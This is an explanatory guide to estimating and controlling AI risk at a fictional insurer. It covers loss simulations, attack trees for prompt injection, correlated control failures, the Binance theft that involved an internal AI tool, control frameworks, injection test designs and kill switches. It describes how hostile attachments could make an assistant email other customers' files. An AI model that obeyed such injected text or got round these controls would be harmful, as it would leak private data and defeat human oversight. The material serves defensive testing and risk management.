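The attempts may also succeed or fail together. Suppose one fraudster sends the same text 20 times in a year, and there is a 2% chance that the assistant always obeys that text and a 98% chance that it never does. The chance of any theft is then 2%, but if one email works, all 20 do. The average is still 0.4 thefts a year, but Calder faces a rare large loss instead of an occasional smaller one. Published success rates for attacks on a single model range from zero to 57% depending on the attacker and the task, so the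 2% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The number of attempts can also change. *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from 2018 or earlier, quotes an operational risk manager who thinks a bank with poor defences may escape attack if criminals believe its defences are strong. Conversely, if word spreads that Calder's assistant follows instructions in attachments, more fraudsters will try to exploit it, and they will already know what works.

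### An average year and a bad year

Calder can express some of this uncertainty by giving each input a range. Suppose its experts are 90% sure that each true value lies between the low and high figures below.

| Assumed input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Share that succeed | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Cost of each theft | $250,000 | $1 million | $4 million |

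The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to simulate many possible years. For each year, the computer draws a number of hostile emails and a success rate from their ranges. It then randomly generates the number of emails that succeed, draws a cost for each theft, and adds the costs together. After simulating tens of thousands of years, it sorts the totals from smallest to largest.

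The result depends on how likely each value within the ranges is, as well as on the ranges themselves. The figures below use a lognormal distribution, in which a value at least four times the median is as likely as one at most a quarter of it.

| Version | Chance of any theft | Average yearly loss | Loss exceeded in one year out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 emails and a 2% success rate, with a range only for cost | 33% | $0.6 million | $3 million |
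| Ranges for all three inputs | 40% | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Ranges for all three, but Calder withdraws the email tool after the first theft | 40% | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |

In every version, Calder loses nothing in most years. Multiplying the middle values would have given $400,000 (0.4 thefts at $1 million each), about a third of the average when all three inputs are ranges. The average is higher because a year with 80 skilful emails raises it far more than a quiet year lowers it.

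The result in the last row was the least obvious before the calculation. Withdrawing the tool doesn't change the chance of a first theft, but it roughly halves the average loss and more than halves the loss in a bad year. A workshop that discussed only hostile emails and filters could miss this effect. Calder therefore needs to estimate how soon it would notice a theft, and its only evidence might be a log that nobody reads until someone complains.

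### Attack paths in a hospital assistant

The 2% success rate also combines several steps, such as getting text into the model's input and making the model follow it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) lays out such steps as attack trees. Its case study models a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors, reads health records and calls outside tools. Each tree starts from an attacker's goal of interfering with treatment, leaking records or blocking access to them. The branches show the preconditions the attacker has to meet and the attack they make possible.

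Every step gets an exploitability score from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws:

> exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The four factors reflect how close the attacker has to get, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. The highest possible score is 3.89. Because nobody had built this system, Nagaraja and Bahsi used the scores of similar flaws in public records.

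A group of steps that an attacker can choose between takes the score of the easiest, while a path whose steps must all be completed takes the score of the hardest. For prompt injection, the attacker first needs a way to put text in front of the model. He could take over a user's computer (3.89), steal a user's login (2.84), be a malicious user himself (2.84), intercept web traffic (2.22) or steal an API key (2.07). Taking over a computer is the easiest of these, so the first step scores 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too.

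Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the path with four sets of defences:

| Defences | Getting text to the model | Injection | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Clean the text and separate it from instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Protect all five ways in, and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

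Protecting users' computers helps only a little, because the attacker can steal a login instead. Human approval, the most expensive measure considered, adds nothing to the score once all five ways in are protected. A firm can therefore use the method to find where it would be paying twice for the same reduction.

The result is different for Calder because anyone can file a claim. A fraudster doesn't need to break in, so the score for getting text to the assistant stays at 3.89 whatever Calder does about logins. By the same rules, cleaning the text would lower the score for Calder's path to 2.22, and adding human approval would lower it to 1.62. Human approval was redundant in the hospital but would be useful at Calder, at least if the approver can see what the assistant is about to send.

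Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that these scores rank paths and are not probabilities, so a fall from 3.89 to 1.62 does not mean that 58% of attacks will stop. Without defences, 13 of the 15 paths in the study received the same overall severity score of 7.5 out of 10, so the method distinguishes between paths mainly when a firm compares defences. Logs and alerts don't change the exploitability score, because they limit the damage instead of making the attack harder.

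One rule in the method also seems too generous to the defender. It rates an injection as difficult when at least half of its preconditions are difficult, but a real attacker would choose the easiest way in, not the typical one. Nagaraja and Bahsi call their treatment of ties conservative, even though rating an even split as difficult makes the attack look harder.

### When controls fail together

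Scenarios can also form chains, and each step in a chain needs an estimate that assumes the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose Calder restricts the assistant to emailing the address on the claim, and the production database key then leaks from a developer's project. If the key allows changes to the database, a thief could replace customers' email addresses with his own and let the assistant send him their files. The address restriction may almost never fail on an ordinary day, but it would offer almost no protection after the key has leaked. The estimate for this chain needs the failure rate after the leak.

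Multiplying ordinary failure rates can therefore make a chain look far less likely than it is. Suppose Calder's injection filter fails against 10% of hostile emails and the address restriction fails against 5%. If the two are independent, both fail against 0.5%, or one hostile email in 200.

But suppose both run in the same email gateway, and a test setting that someone forgot to switch off disables both for 2% of hostile emails. The overall failure rates are still 10% and 5%, because they include those cases. Both controls now fail together against about 2.2% of hostile emails, more than four times as many as the multiplication suggests:

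> 2% + 98% × 8.2% × 3.1% ≈ 2.2%

Here the failure rates of 8.2% and 3.1% apply while the gateway is set correctly. Testing the two controls separately would give the right rates but not reveal the problem. Calder would have to identify what the controls share, such as a gateway, an administrator, a supplier or a credential.

From the overall rates alone, Calder can conclude only that both controls fail together at most 5% of the time, the lower of the two rates. This corresponds to the rule that a path is as easy as its hardest step. The rule can exaggerate the danger of a long chain of independent steps, but using it doesn't require an unchecked assumption of independence. This matters in the hospital trees because all seven paths for blocking access to records share the same preconditions, including weak authentication and missing limits on queries, so one mistake could open several paths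 at once.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises the exchange's own account, which has four main stages:

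1. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance replaces his computer and resets his credentials, but the attackers have already learned his role and his colleagues' names.
2. In September, the attackers pose as recruiters and interview a different engineer. They give him a coding exercise that contains malware, which Binance's security software doesn't recognise.
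3. On 20 October, the attackers use his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belongs to the engineer from June, and it holds a token that allows its user to deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems.
4. On 29 October, they deploy a container that runs a malicious script. It reaches the service that signs transactions, and the attackers empty wallets that are connected to the internet.

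Binance had protections at several of these points, but they weren't independent. In KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn*, the security consultant Christian Haschek says that multiple signatures, secure hardware and offline storage work only if the people and machines that sign transactions are secure. One compromised laptop seems to have been enough to let the attackers use the signing system. Multiplying the failure rates of such protections could have produced a tiny probability and left out the route the attackers used.

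The attempts weren't independent either. Binance detected the June intrusion and responded sensibly, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the wallet team. A firm that recorded this as a successful defence might have lowered its estimate of the risk when the risk was rising.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the October theft counts as the 58th attempt, about 1.7% succeeded, slightly less than the rate Calder assumes for hostile emails. Because the one success took $6.3 billion, the average loss per attempt would still be about $109 million before recoveries.

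The cost also depended on the speed of the response. The blockchain analysis firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis found that most of the money moved within about 20 minutes, according to KBC, but the thieves were still taking assets nearly four hours after the first transfer. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Anyone estimating loss magnitude therefore has to state whether the figure is before or after recoveries.

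People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. The day after it, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign of AI. Four days later, Binance disclosed that the attackers had used its internal tool. UNN's *Through a fake job interview*, which cites Fortune, concludes that the attackers relied mainly on traditional phishing and that AI played a part through Binance's own software.

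Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the victim's own AI tool the new element in the Binance hack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports him saying that the infected package manager, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions did not require a language model. Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao put more emphasis on AI. Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* reports his warning that AI makes hacking easier because it can search code for flaws more thoroughly than people can. That may well be true in general, but none of the stages Binance described involved such a search.

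The main question is whether the attackers could have taken over the other two computers without the AI tool. Binance did not explain what the tool was or how it gave them control, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. If the attackers had an equally easy route, removing the tool would have changed little. If the tool had unusually wide access to engineers' computers, it may have made the theft possible. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), but a firm would probably do that whether or not the attackers had needed the tool.

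### Where the inputs come from

Calder's own records are the best place to start. It could search last year's attachments for hidden text and count the ones that contain instructions. The search would miss attacks that the software doesn't recognise, but the count would give Calder a minimum number of hostile emails instead of a guess.

Loss databases, such as the one ORX runs for its members, can help estimate the cost of rare events. They are less useful for AI, because the records are recent and firms haven't always noted whether AI was involved. In August 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) proposed extra loss flags as part of a new EU classification of operational losses. Experts cited in WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* say these flags could let banks track risks that cut across categories, including AI. ORX has a similar flag for AI-related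 events. Flags will make such losses easier to count over the next few years, but the count will still omit losses that nobody recorded. To turn a count into a rate, Calder would also need to know how many firms run similar assistants and how much they use them.

Public incident databases include both actual losses and hazards that haven't caused any. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) covers a service that lets AI agents trade on users' accounts without built-in loss limits. Its AI-generated summary describes possible harm but no actual loss. *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), from the same OECD collection, records a $4.7 million theft in which attackers used AI tools. Counting both as loss events would overstate the frequency of losses, and neither entry would help estimate the cost of 300 stolen medical reports.

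Insurance prices could in principle provide an outside estimate, since an insurer that charges too little for a risk loses money, but they may be unreliable. *Modelling cyber risk* reports a complaint from John Elbl, of the catastrophe modelling firm Air, that many underwriters of cyber insurance did no real underwriting and simply set a price for the policy limit. Underwriting may have improved in the years since, but a premium also covers the insurer's expenses and profit, and reflects what competitors charge.

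Exclusions provide even less numerical evidence, because an insurer may exclude a risk when it expects large losses or when it can't estimate them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. Such an exclusion still matters to Calder's calculation, because Calder bears the full amount of any loss its policy doesn't cover. Even a valid policy may pay too late. Gilles Mawas of BNP Paribas, also quoted in the article, saw little point in recovering half of a loss of several billion euros after two years if the bank had already failed.

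Expert estimates fill most of the remaining gaps, and they have the biases that bank supervisors warned about. Calder can check each expert by asking for 90% ranges on questions with known answers. If only half of someone's ranges contain the right answer, the ranges are too narrow, and Calder should also widen that person's ranges for the hostile emails.

### Language models as risk raters

A firm without enough experts may ask a language model instead. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 people who work in information security or IT. The people and the models read an invented supplier's 18 answers about its security, one for each topic in a widely used set of controls, and rated the risk from 0 to 10. Each model did this five times.

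The people's ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87, which was further from the models than the 3.12 average for less experienced staff. The people's and models' ratings were largely consistent on which answers were more worrying, with a correlation of 0.81. In both sets of ratings, the most worrying answer on average was that the supplier had listed only 85% of its software.

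Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the study shows only that the models gave lower ratings than people did. The supplier was invented, so there is no true level of risk to compare the ratings with. The supplier's answers were also mostly reassuring, so a low rating may have been reasonable. The human ratings for a single answer had a typical standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap of 1.66 between the human and model averages. Only 21 of the 50 people worked in information security.

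The pattern has exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the incomplete software list as riskier than the people did, and ChatGPT 5 gave slightly higher ratings for vulnerability management and staff training. ChatGPT 5's overall average, 2.92, was not significantly different from that of the less experienced staff. Newer models may behave differently. Calder could reasonably use a model to sort a long list of supplier answers for review, but shouldn't use the ratings as likelihoods, because a rating of 2 out of 10 doesn't mean a 20% chance of a loss, whether a model or a person gives it.

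### Are the figures only guesses?

Many practitioners distrust such estimates. Rohan Amin, then head of information security at JP Morgan, described modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess", according to *Modelling cyber risk*. FAIR's critics in the article say its results are only as reliable as its inputs, which for cyber attacks are guesswork.

They are right that simulation adds no evidence. If Calder's experts have never seen a hostile attachment, simulating ten thousand years doesn't supply the missing experience. The output can also look more scientific than it is, and a board that sees "$1.2 million" may not ask where the 2% came from.

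The usual reply is that a firm has to guess anyway, and writing down ranges shows what it has guessed. The common alternative is a risk matrix, a grid that combines categories of likelihood and cost into a colour. When someone at Calder marks prompt injection as "amber", a colleague can't tell whether he meant 5 hostile emails or 80. If he writes "5 to 80 hostile emails", she can disagree with him and look for evidence.

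Risk matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, and that it can reliably compare only a small share of possible pairs. Matrices do especially badly when rare events tend to be the expensive ones, which is common in operational risk. Suppose Calder's matrix counts a likelihood below 10% a year as low, and a cost between $500,000 and $5 million as medium:

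| Risk | Likelihood | Cost | Colour | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% (medium) | $0.6 million (medium) | Amber | $66,000 |
| B | 9% (low) | $4.9 million (medium) | Green | $441,000 |

Calder would deal with A first, although B costs nearly seven times as much on average.

The argument for ranges is strongest when a decision stays the same across most of them. Suppose limiting the assistant to the address on the claim costs $20,000 a year and prevents nearly all thefts. With the assumed range of costs, a theft costs $1.4 million on average, so the limit pays for itself if it prevents one theft about every 70 years. At 20 hostile emails a year, that is a success rate of about 0.07%. Calder would need more than 4,000 tests with no successes to show that the true rate is lower. Someone who thinks the 2% is only a guess can therefore still agree that the limit is worth buying.

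Other decisions do depend on the guesses. Having a second person read every letter before it goes out might cost Calder $800,000 a year. That looks worthwhile if thefts cost $1.2 million a year on average, but not if they cost $0.6 million. Which figure applies depends on whether Calder would withdraw the email tool after the first theft. Calder can't settle this by running more simulations. It would learn more by sending a harmless test file to an outside address and timing how long its staff take to notice.

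## How can an organisation show that its controls work?

An organisation can show that a control works by setting a pass mark, testing the control against the step in the scenario that it should stop, and keeping the result. A written policy is weaker evidence because it records only what someone intended. A supplier's certificate is also weaker because it can't cover how the customer set up the system.

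### From scenario to control plan

A control plan goes through the scenario step by step. For each step, Calder Mutual chooses a measure that prevents it, detects it or limits the damage. It then specifies who will run the measure, how the measure will be tested and what record the test should leave. A step with no measure stays in the plan as a gap that the scenario's owner has to accept or pay to close.

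The table covers Calder's four scenarios, plus the reply to the wrong Margaret Hughes, which is also a data exposure. Calder has not yet introduced most of these controls.

| Scenario | Step in the path | Control | Control owner | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | A handler pastes a report into a personal chatbot account during an outage | Prevents: a second approved tool | IT | Planned outage | Work done in the second tool |
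| Data exposure | The assistant opens the file of a customer with the same name | Prevents: search by claim number only | IT | Permission check | Files opened |
| Credential leakage | The coding agent saves a database key with the project | Detects: scan of code, settings and transcripts | Software development | Planted fake keys | Copies found and missed |
| Credential leakage | A stranger signs in with the key | Prevents: database refuses outside connections | IT | Sign-in attempt from outside | Refusal and alert times |
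| Prompt injection | The model follows hidden text | Prevents some attacks: injection filter | IT | Adversarial documents | Forbidden requests |
| Prompt injection | The assistant emails other people's files | Limits: one claim file, one address | IT | Forbidden requests made directly | Requests refused |
| Hallucination | The draft cites a clause that isn't in the policy | Prevents: quotation check | IT | Drafts with invented clauses | Drafts blocked |
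| Hallucination | The handler misses the error | Detects: review beside the clause | Head of claims | Seeded errors | Errors caught, by type |

Least privilege reduces the harm in three of the four scenarios. If an account can open only one claim, that limits the damage from a misdirected reply, a stolen credential or an injected search for other people's files. It does not stop the system from inventing a flood exclusion. Logging helps with all four, because Calder needs the log to trace a misdirected email, a stolen key, an injected instruction or every letter with the same false clause. Shared controls save money, but one fault can weaken protection against several scenarios. Calder should therefore use the same name for a control wherever it appears, so that a failed test of that control counts against every scenario that relies on it.

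Published lists can help fill the control column. FINOS, for example, labels its mitigations as preventive or detective. It classes preserving source access controls as detective, although keeping a document's access list would mainly prevent exposure. Calder should therefore decide for itself how each measure affects the path.

### On paper, in design and in use

Suppose Calder's policy allows the assistant to email only the address on the claim. If the email software still accepts any address, the control exists only on paper. If IT writes the rule into the software but checks only the "To" field, the control runs every day but is badly designed, because an injected instruction could still make the assistant copy in a stranger. Even a well-designed rule can fail in use, for example if an administrator switches it off to clear a backlog and forgets to switch it back on.

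A few attempts to break the rule can reveal a design fault. To show that the rule works in use, Calder needs evidence over a period, such as a six-month record of changes to the setting. In this case it can check every email the assistant sent, rather than a sample, by using a short program to compare the address on each email with the address on the claim.

Mushahwar and Rippe (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, expect examiners to ask where a firm has implemented a control, who owns it, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. The two Lowenstein Sandler lawyers advise firms to answer from a system log instead of a policy binder. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which covers firms that have to reconstruct an AI-related loss for their insurer, similarly separates policies and access controls from test results and monitoring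 records.

System evidence can also be weak. A filter, for example, can be switched on and still let through every hostile attachment. *Verification & Testing*, a template for Microsoft administrators in American finance, includes a test that a security extension reads "enabled", but warns that such checks do not by themselves prove a control effective.

### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

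On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), which gives American financial firms a detailed catalogue of controls and evidence. It adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to finance, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the framework, and more than 100 financial institutions contributed to it. It is not binding, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026).

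FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that a firm begins with a questionnaire, which places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The firm first reads six statements for the most advanced stage, on business impact, governance, deployment, third-party AI, organisational goals and data sensitivity. If any of them applies, the firm stops there; otherwise it moves down a stage. The stage determines how many control objectives apply: 21 at "Initial", 126 at "Minimal", 193 at "Evolving" and all 230 at "Embedded".

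One matching statement is enough, so a single system can determine the whole firm's stage. Calder has only two AI tools, but its claims assistant writes to customers and handles medical details. The "Minimal" stage covers AI that does neither, so Calder would face at least 193 objectives. That is a lot for an insurer with 1,200 staff, although many objectives probably match controls it already has.

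FTI Consulting also notes that a firm can't complete the questionnaire without knowing where it uses AI, yet building that inventory is one of the framework's requirements. A firm that overlooks its shadow AI may place itself too low and drop the controls it most needs. FTI Consulting suggests choosing the higher stage when in doubt. FTI Consulting sells help with this work, but the advice is sensible for any organisation whose staff can paste whatever they like into a chatbot.

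KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by contributors to the framework, describes the framework's main document as a matrix that links each control objective to a risk statement, a principle such as privacy or fairness, the stages where the objective applies and guidance on implementation. The objectives fall under NIST's four functions, with 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. A separate reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 sample controls and 920 examples of evidence in total.

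Calder can follow one risk through this structure. Firms may adapt the risk statements, so Calder writes its own: "The claims assistant could disclose a claimant's medical details to another person." A relevant objective is Measure 2.10.1, which *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Braswell, 2026) summarises as examining the privacy risks of AI systems, documenting the results and setting up ways to manage incidents such as data breaches. Calder's control is a permission check before each release, with a named person to handle any misdirected email. Its evidence would be a dated list of the files the assistant opened during the check, the account's permissions on that day, a record of any fault repaired and the result of a second check after the repair.

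Calder could also meet the wording of Measure 2.10.1 with much less. An accurate report that the assistant can open all 400,000 records would count as examining the risk, even if nobody then restricted the account's access. Calder should therefore add evidence from daily use under objective MS-2.4.1, which covers monitoring in production. Following the reference guide's examples doesn't guarantee that an auditor or regulator will be satisfied, and KPMG advises firms to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it.

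Calder also can't take its pass marks from the framework, because they depend on how much loss Calder's leadership will accept. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) finds a related gap in AI risk frameworks such as NIST's, which don't specify the evidence for the Measure function.

### SAFE-AI and the AI Controls Matrix

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and more technical. It matches threats to AI systems with security controls from NIST's existing catalogue, SP 800-53. It does this separately for a system's environment, platform, model and data, because the same control may need a different check in each. It also provides interview questions for assessors and discusses the residual risk. An assessor who knows ordinary IT security could use these questions on Calder's assistant without learning a new process.

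SAFE-AI would help Calder less with false letters because it leaves out reliability and fairness. It also defines AI data as the data used for training and tuning, which excludes Calder's largest exposure, the customer records that the assistant searches while it runs. An assessor would have to cover those records under another heading, such as storage in the system's environment.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides its AI Controls Matrix into 18 domains and writes separate guidance for suppliers and customers. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) calls for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. For this control, customers mostly read the supplier's audit report and look for gaps. That suits a firm that buys its model, but the supplier's auditor won't discover that Calder's own account can open every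 file. Under the guidance, customers should also verify that a supplier's repair addresses the risk to their own system.

Calder could use the FS AI RMF to check its coverage, SAFE-AI to prepare its assessors' questions, and the AI Controls Matrix to divide work with its supplier. Working through all three in full would mostly duplicate the evidence under different reference numbers.

### A test and a pass mark for each scenario

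The right pass mark depends on what carries out the control. If ordinary software enforces a rule, one failure means that the rule has a fault, so Calder should accept none. If the result depends on a model or a tired handler, some failures are inevitable, so Calder needs to set a maximum failure rate. The pass marks below are examples that Calder's leadership would adjust to its risk appetite.

To test for data exposure, Calder invents customers who share names and sends the assistant 300 emails from them without claim numbers. The assistant passes if it asks for the number every time and opens no file. Calder should also send some emails with one wrong digit in the claim number. A search by claim number alone would open whichever file has that number, so this test would show that the software must also compare the sender's address with the claim.

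Use of personal chatbot accounts is harder to test for, because Calder can't see its handlers' phones. It can switch off the claims assistant for two hours and count the summaries that handlers produce with the second approved tool. If they produce at least 90% of the usual number with that tool, few can be using anything else. A result of 60% would be ambiguous, because some handlers may have waited for the assistant to come back, but it would justify an anonymous survey.

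A fake credential gives no access and raises an alert when someone tries to use it. Calder can plant 20 of them in test projects, in forms that scanners tend to miss, such as database connection strings and passwords inside saved commands. It then gives the coding agent ordinary work and scans the agent's settings, transcripts and proposed code for copies. The scan passes if it finds every copy. A tester should also try one of the credentials from an outside computer. The database must refuse the connection, and staff must revoke the credential within 15 minutes of the attempt. At the rate of 1,000 records an hour assumed earlier, a thief with a real credential would copy about 250 records in that time.

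For prompt injection, testers write 300 claim documents that tell the assistant to open another invented customer's file and email it to an address that Calder controls. The test passes only if no more than six documents lead the model to request this, which matches the 2% success rate in Calder's estimate, and no file is sent. Someone should also play a persistent fraudster who studies each reply before writing the next attachment.

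Calder can test the limits on files and addresses without attacking the model. A tester writes the request that the model would write after a successful prompt injection and sends it straight to the email tool, trying the "To" field, the copy fields and a picture link in turn. A few dozen such requests cover the ways Calder knows data could get out, far fewer than the thousands of attacks needed to show that the model itself almost never follows injected instructions.

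Two tests are needed for hallucination. In the first, the quotation check must block every draft that contains an invented clause. In the second, Calder tests the handlers by adding 100 drafts with known errors to their normal work, including misread clauses, omitted deadlines and last year's excess. Software holds these drafts back after approval so that none reaches a claimant. If handlers miss 13 or fewer, Calder can be about 95% confident that they miss less than 20% of such errors. Missing 20 would not show this, because handlers who usually miss more than 20% could get the same result by chance.

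The timing of the seeded errors affects the test result. Handlers review about 1,700 drafts a month, of which perhaps eight contain a real error. Seeding a hundred errors in one month would make mistakes so common that handlers would start looking for them. Spreading them over a year would only double the usual rate, but Calder would wait a year for the full result. Six months seems a reasonable compromise.

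The record of each test should include the date, the tester, the inputs, the pass mark, the result and the versions of the model, system prompt and settings. Without the versions, nobody can tell later whether the result still applies. NIST advice, reproduced on myctrl.tools, is to document the range of test conditions and to use attack exercises to look for gaps between claimed and actual performance.

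### Monitoring and response

Tests only check controls on the days they are run. Between tests, Calder depends on indicators, each of which needs a threshold that triggers an action. Refused requests for other customers' files may mean someone is attempting prompt injection. If handlers approve most letters about cover within ten seconds, they have probably stopped reading them. A rise in complaints that mention the same clause may mean the assistant is repeating a false statement.

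In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says that most institutions using AI have not defined abnormal behaviour. They would therefore not know when to switch a system off. His example of the cost of delay, which did not involve AI, is Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated an old program in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. At that rate, nearly $10 million a minute, even a 15-minute response would have cost about $150 million. For fast systems, software has to trigger the first restriction without waiting for a person.

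Switching everything off can itself cause a loss, so Meghji recommends first slowing the system down, then restricting what it can do, then adding human approval, and only then stopping it. Calder's software could cut off the assistant's access to email after three refused requests in an hour. Handlers would have to send the 160 or so letters that the assistant normally sends without review each working day. At ten minutes each, that is about 27 hours of work a day, or between three and four extra people. Managers will be reluctant to cut off access if Calder hasn't arranged for this extra staff.

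NIST's framework also calls for both working mechanisms to bypass or deactivate a misbehaving system and people who understand their responsibilities, according to the wording reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*. NIST's profile for generative AI adds a procedure for escalating incidents that meet set criteria for deactivation, as myctrl.tools' *MG-2.4-002* shows. The FS AI RMF also includes shutdown mechanisms, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

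An organisation needs evidence that a system stopped, as well as a record of the order to stop it. *AIREP* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence about AI decisions, describes a draft standard that distinguishes between sending a control order, receiving it, enforcing it and observing its effect. At Calder, an administrator might disable the assistant while 50 finished replies wait in the email queue. A drill should therefore count the messages sent after the order, and pass only if none are sent after the first minute. To test revocation, someone has to try the old key and any refresh token that came with it, and confirm that both fail.

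Calder needs the log to correct false outputs. If one letter cites a nonexistent exclusion, Calder has to find every other letter that cites it, write to those claimants and check whether anyone has already acted on the statement. To rehearse this, the head of claims can pick a real clause at random and ask for all of last quarter's letters that mention it. A complete list within one working day would be a reasonable pass mark. The log also needs its own access limits and deletion dates.

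Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive also quoted by American Banker, wants the plan to specify who has authority to stop the system, what triggers that decision, what replaces the system and who tells regulators and customers. He doesn't count a kill switch as a control until the bank has tested it in production. Calder should rehearse at an awkward time, such as a Sunday evening, because an attacker may strike then.

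### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was when Calder tested it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, includes an "Evidence Validity Register" and rules for invalidating evidence. Calder could do the same by adding a column to its control plan that lists the changes that would invalidate each result.

| Change | Example at Calder | Tests to repeat |
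|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model or sends some requests to another one | Adversarial documents and a sample of letters |
| Tool | The assistant can now send calendar invitations | Direct forbidden requests and adversarial documents |
| Data | New policy wording takes effect in January | Quotation check and a sample of letters |
| Permissions | IT widens the assistant's account to fix a fault | Permission check and direct forbidden requests |
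| People | Handlers get half as much time per letter | Seeded errors |

A successful attack on a similar system should also trigger a test, even if nothing at Calder has changed. The Cloud Security Alliance lists new model deployments, regulatory updates and security incidents as reasons for an extra assessment.

A yearly review can miss a serious fault. The Copilot error that exposed labelled emails to the assistant lasted at least 20 days for some customers. A single test on a random day of the year would have had roughly a 5% chance of falling within those 20 days, while a weekly test would have caught the error. An accurate review can also be out of date a month later because the supplier has updated the model. KPMG's *How AI Is Changing Model Risk Management* recommends moving from point-in-time checks to continuous ones, scaled to the risk.

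Calder can't repeat a six-month test of its handlers every time a setting changes. It can run a small set of automatic tests every night, for example 50 fixed questions about cover, 20 adversarial documents and ten forbidden requests, and save the full tests for the changes in the table. The nightly tests would also give some warning if the supplier updated the model without announcing it. Attackers may learn to avoid fixed tests, and developers may tune the system to pass them, so testers should replace some of the documents each month.

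### What banks do in practice

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many banks have stronger checks before they deploy a model than afterwards. Risk.net, a trade publication, surveyed 44 banks for its *Model Risk Benchmarking* study. A third keep no logs for generative AI models, and few review prompt logs systematically, though larger firms concentrate on their riskier uses. Few formally evaluate whether human review works. The largest international banks and some newer competitors use tools to test it, while others rely on judgement. Many banks have no documented plan for the failure of their most important models.

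A third of 44 is about 15 banks. Even if the banks were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. A bank without logs may also use generative AI only for minor tasks. Still, *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) reports that FINRA, which regulates American brokerages, recommends that they monitor prompts and outputs continuously, and a bank that keeps no logs can't do that. The finding on human review is more worrying for a firm like Calder, because it relies on handlers to catch false letters and nobody has measured how many they miss.

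The study also found that banks are automating their tests of generative AI, sometimes using one language model to evaluate another's output. Few let the evaluating model approve a system by itself. That caution seems right, because the evaluating model, like the handlers, needs to be tested with seeded errors.

The claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches comes from a headline in American Banker, and the survey doesn't support it. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, asked 230 American banking professionals in the first half of 2026 which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. The 72% is the sum of the 34% of answers that named kill-switch protocols and the 38% that named reporting AI failures to regulators.

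The survey shows where bankers feel least ready, but not how many banks could stop a model. A banker who chose failure reporting may work at a bank with an excellent kill switch, or with none. One who chose kill switches may work at a bank where the kill switch is just the weakest part of a good programme. Several respondents could also work for the same bank. Finding out how many banks could stop a model would require asking each bank when it last switched one off in production, how long this took and what did the model's work in the meantime.

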